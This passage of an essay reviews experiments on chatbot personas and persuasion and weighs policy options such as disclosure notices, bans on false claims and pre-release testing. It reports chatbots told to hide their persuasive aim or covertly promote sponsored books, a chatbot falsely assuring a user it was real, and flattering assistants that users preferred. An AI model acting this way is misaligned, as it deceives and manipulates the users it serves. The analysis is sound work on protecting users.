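Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested notices in live conversation. A chatbot that supposedly represented a campaign argued for a policy with 1,500 UK adults. The researchers varied only the notice:

| What people saw | Average change in opinion (points out of 100) |
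|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. In every group, including the one with no label, at least 98% said they had talked to one. The customers who received automated sales calls did not already know they were talking to a machine, which helps explain why a notice reduced that company's sales so much.

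A notice describing the chatbot's aim halved its effect, but an ordinary business might see a smaller reduction. The notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide that it was trying to persuade. That would make most people suspicious, and an honest company would have no such instruction to reveal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of revealing this instruction from that of the rest of the notice. They add that people may get used to such notices, and that the truthfulness of a notice depends on the company that writes it.

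Another experiment suggests that people care about motives. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who received a strong warning about a model's political bias rated it less persuasive (d = −0.31) and trusted AI chatbots slightly less.

Notices that disclose a chatbot's aim could also weaken good causes. The people who learned the chatbot's aim found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign, and a vaccination campaign might provoke the same reaction. None of these experiments tested a notice about the persona itself, such as "We chose this voice because customers buy more from it."

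### Plain defaults with user choice

The pharmacy could offer "Medicines help" by default and let customers switch Maya on. People who enjoy the character could keep it, and others could avoid it. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found cold and warm versions equally helpful, so a plain default may be nearly as useful.

However, letting users choose a persona might increase its effect. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people sliders that adjusted eight of a chatbot's traits, including vibrancy and subservience. People wanted different personalities for advice about a stressful deadline and for talking through a nightmare, and they valued the control. They also saw the chatbot as more humanlike and reported greater trust in it. The sample is small, and reported trust isn't the same as compliance, but the result suggests developers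 shouldn't treat user choice as a complete safeguard.

People may also choose persona features that are bad for them. In a three-week trial, most participants preferred the chatbot that agreed with them too readily, even though using it made them less satisfied with their real social lives. A developer could let users choose the voice and the jokes without offering a setting for flattery.

### Bans on false claims

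A ban on assistants claiming to be human would barely restrict honest developers if it made an exception for fiction, as Anthropic's rules for Claude do, because a company would lose only what it had gained by deceiving people. Ballot and colleagues' experiment suggests that the claim can make an assistant more persuasive, and Thongbue Wongbandue asked the chatbot Billie for its address only after it assured him that it was real.

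There is less evidence that false credentials work. Calling the speaker an "expert" made no difference in Boissin and colleagues' experiment, and Gallegos and colleagues' messages were not significantly more persuasive when labeled as written by a human policy expert. Neither experiment tested a medical title, which might matter more to someone deciding whether to take a tablet. But the case for a ban, like the case for the laws on false credentials, doesn't depend on the average effect.

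A harder objection is that deception sometimes does good. Ballot and colleagues' false label helped correct mistaken beliefs about a disease, and a health agency might argue that the lie was worth telling. But the chatbot also reduced those beliefs when people knew it was an AI. An agency that lied would risk its reputation for a modest gain, and the people it most needs to reach already suspect a conspiracy.

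### Limits in high-stakes settings and for minors

Developers could instead allow elaborate personas for recipes and games but restrict them in medicine, finance and law. The trust-game experiment supports leaving everyday uses unrestricted. Two findings support more caution in health. The false human label made a difference for COVID-19 beliefs but not for the wider range of beliefs in the earlier experiment, and training models to be warm made them less accurate on medical questions. No one has compared the same persona in low-stakes and high-stakes settings, so the evidence for this approach is still indirect.

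Removing warmth from those settings would deprive people of it when they may need it most. Poungpeth and colleagues found encouragement in 53% of replies about mental health, compared with 20% across all subjects. A frightened patient may stop listening to an assistant that suddenly becomes cold. The restriction would also be hard to apply to general-purpose assistants, because a user can ask about a recipe and then about a lump in her breast in the same conversation. Banning invented credentials and unjustified reassurance in these conversations would be more practical than banning warmth.

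The case for stricter limits for minors rests mostly on caution. That is reasonable when a mistake could affect a child's friendships for years and a developer can easily relax a restriction later. But stricter limits may also take away a harmless tutor or story character. Limits on romance, claims to have feelings and pressure to keep chatting would address the main worries and leave most educational characters intact.

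### Separating personas from selling

A developer could also let a character help people but not sell to them. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 American e-book readers each chose a book. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. These were the shares who chose a sponsored one:

| How people chose | Chose a sponsored book |
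|---|---|
| Search page that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% |

The chat format by itself made no significant difference, but the share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to sell. Salvi and colleagues did not vary the chatbot's persona, so the experiment can't show whether a friendly character sells more than a plain one. It does suggest that changing the assistant's goal would achieve more than changing its name.

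The labels reduced the share by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. They might still have helped a little, because the margin of error is about seven points either way and the researchers tested the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one. People also had little reason to resist, because the sponsored books were no worse on average than the others. A more serious test would use a sponsored painkiller that was wrong for the customer.

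Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial aims. For example, Maya could explain how medicines interact, while an ordinary page listed products and prices. But advice and selling often overlap. When a customer asks which painkiller to buy, any answer promotes something. A company that trained its model on sales figures might also teach it to favour profitable products without instructing it to. An auditor would therefore have to check the assistant's recommendations as well as its instructions.

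Customers can't do this checking themselves. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its aim, it still influenced many choices, but only 15% of people reported noticing any bias.

### Testing compliance before release

A developer could test a feature's effects instead of banning it in advance. Before launching Maya, the pharmacy could randomly assign customers to Maya or the plain version, have both give identical advice, and compare what customers buy or do. The test should include some recommendations that serve the company better than the customer. If customers followed those more often when Maya gave them, the company would have evidence that the persona was overriding their judgement.

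Such a test needs many people. Suppose 20% of customers would follow a poor recommendation from the plain version, and the company wants to rule out a rise of two percentage points. If Maya had no effect, the company would need about 5,000 customers per version for an 80% chance of ruling out that rise. Few academic researchers could afford a test of this size, but a large company could run it in days. The company would have to use harmless recommendations, such as a more expensive brand of the same medicine, because deliberately giving customers unsafe advice would be unethical.

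The same data could help a company make its assistant more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues used records of 56,283 conversations to train the model that picked the most persuasive replies. For this reason, the UK AI Security Institute does not release most of the transcripts from its later experiments. A company that tested ten voices to find the dangerous one would also learn which sold best. Outside auditors could reduce this risk by setting limits in advance and reporting only whether each version passed.

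A short test would also miss effects that take weeks to appear, such as the attachment that grew during the four-week trial. Developers would therefore need to keep monitoring companion chatbots after release.

### Different rules for different cultures

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues oppose blanket restrictions and favour rules that depend on the use, the system and its users. They think humanlike features could improve everyday, low-risk conversations. If a feature pleases users in Brazil but puts them off in Japan, a single global rule will suit one country better than the other.

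Companies could also use local tuning to increase their influence. If a company learned that Brazilians trust warmer chatbots more, it could make its Brazilian assistant warmer and use the extra trust to sell. The assistant's advice would be no better, so an apparently successful adaptation could be a sign that users there need more protection. The experiments on sales calls suggest that a company could do the same for groups of customers within a country.

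The evidence for national differences is also too weak to support separate rules for each country, because it comes from small exploratory comparisons. A developer could still account for culture by banning false claims everywhere and testing other features locally. If a feature made users more likely to follow poor recommendations in Brazil but not in Japan, the developer would remove it in Brazil, even if users there liked it.
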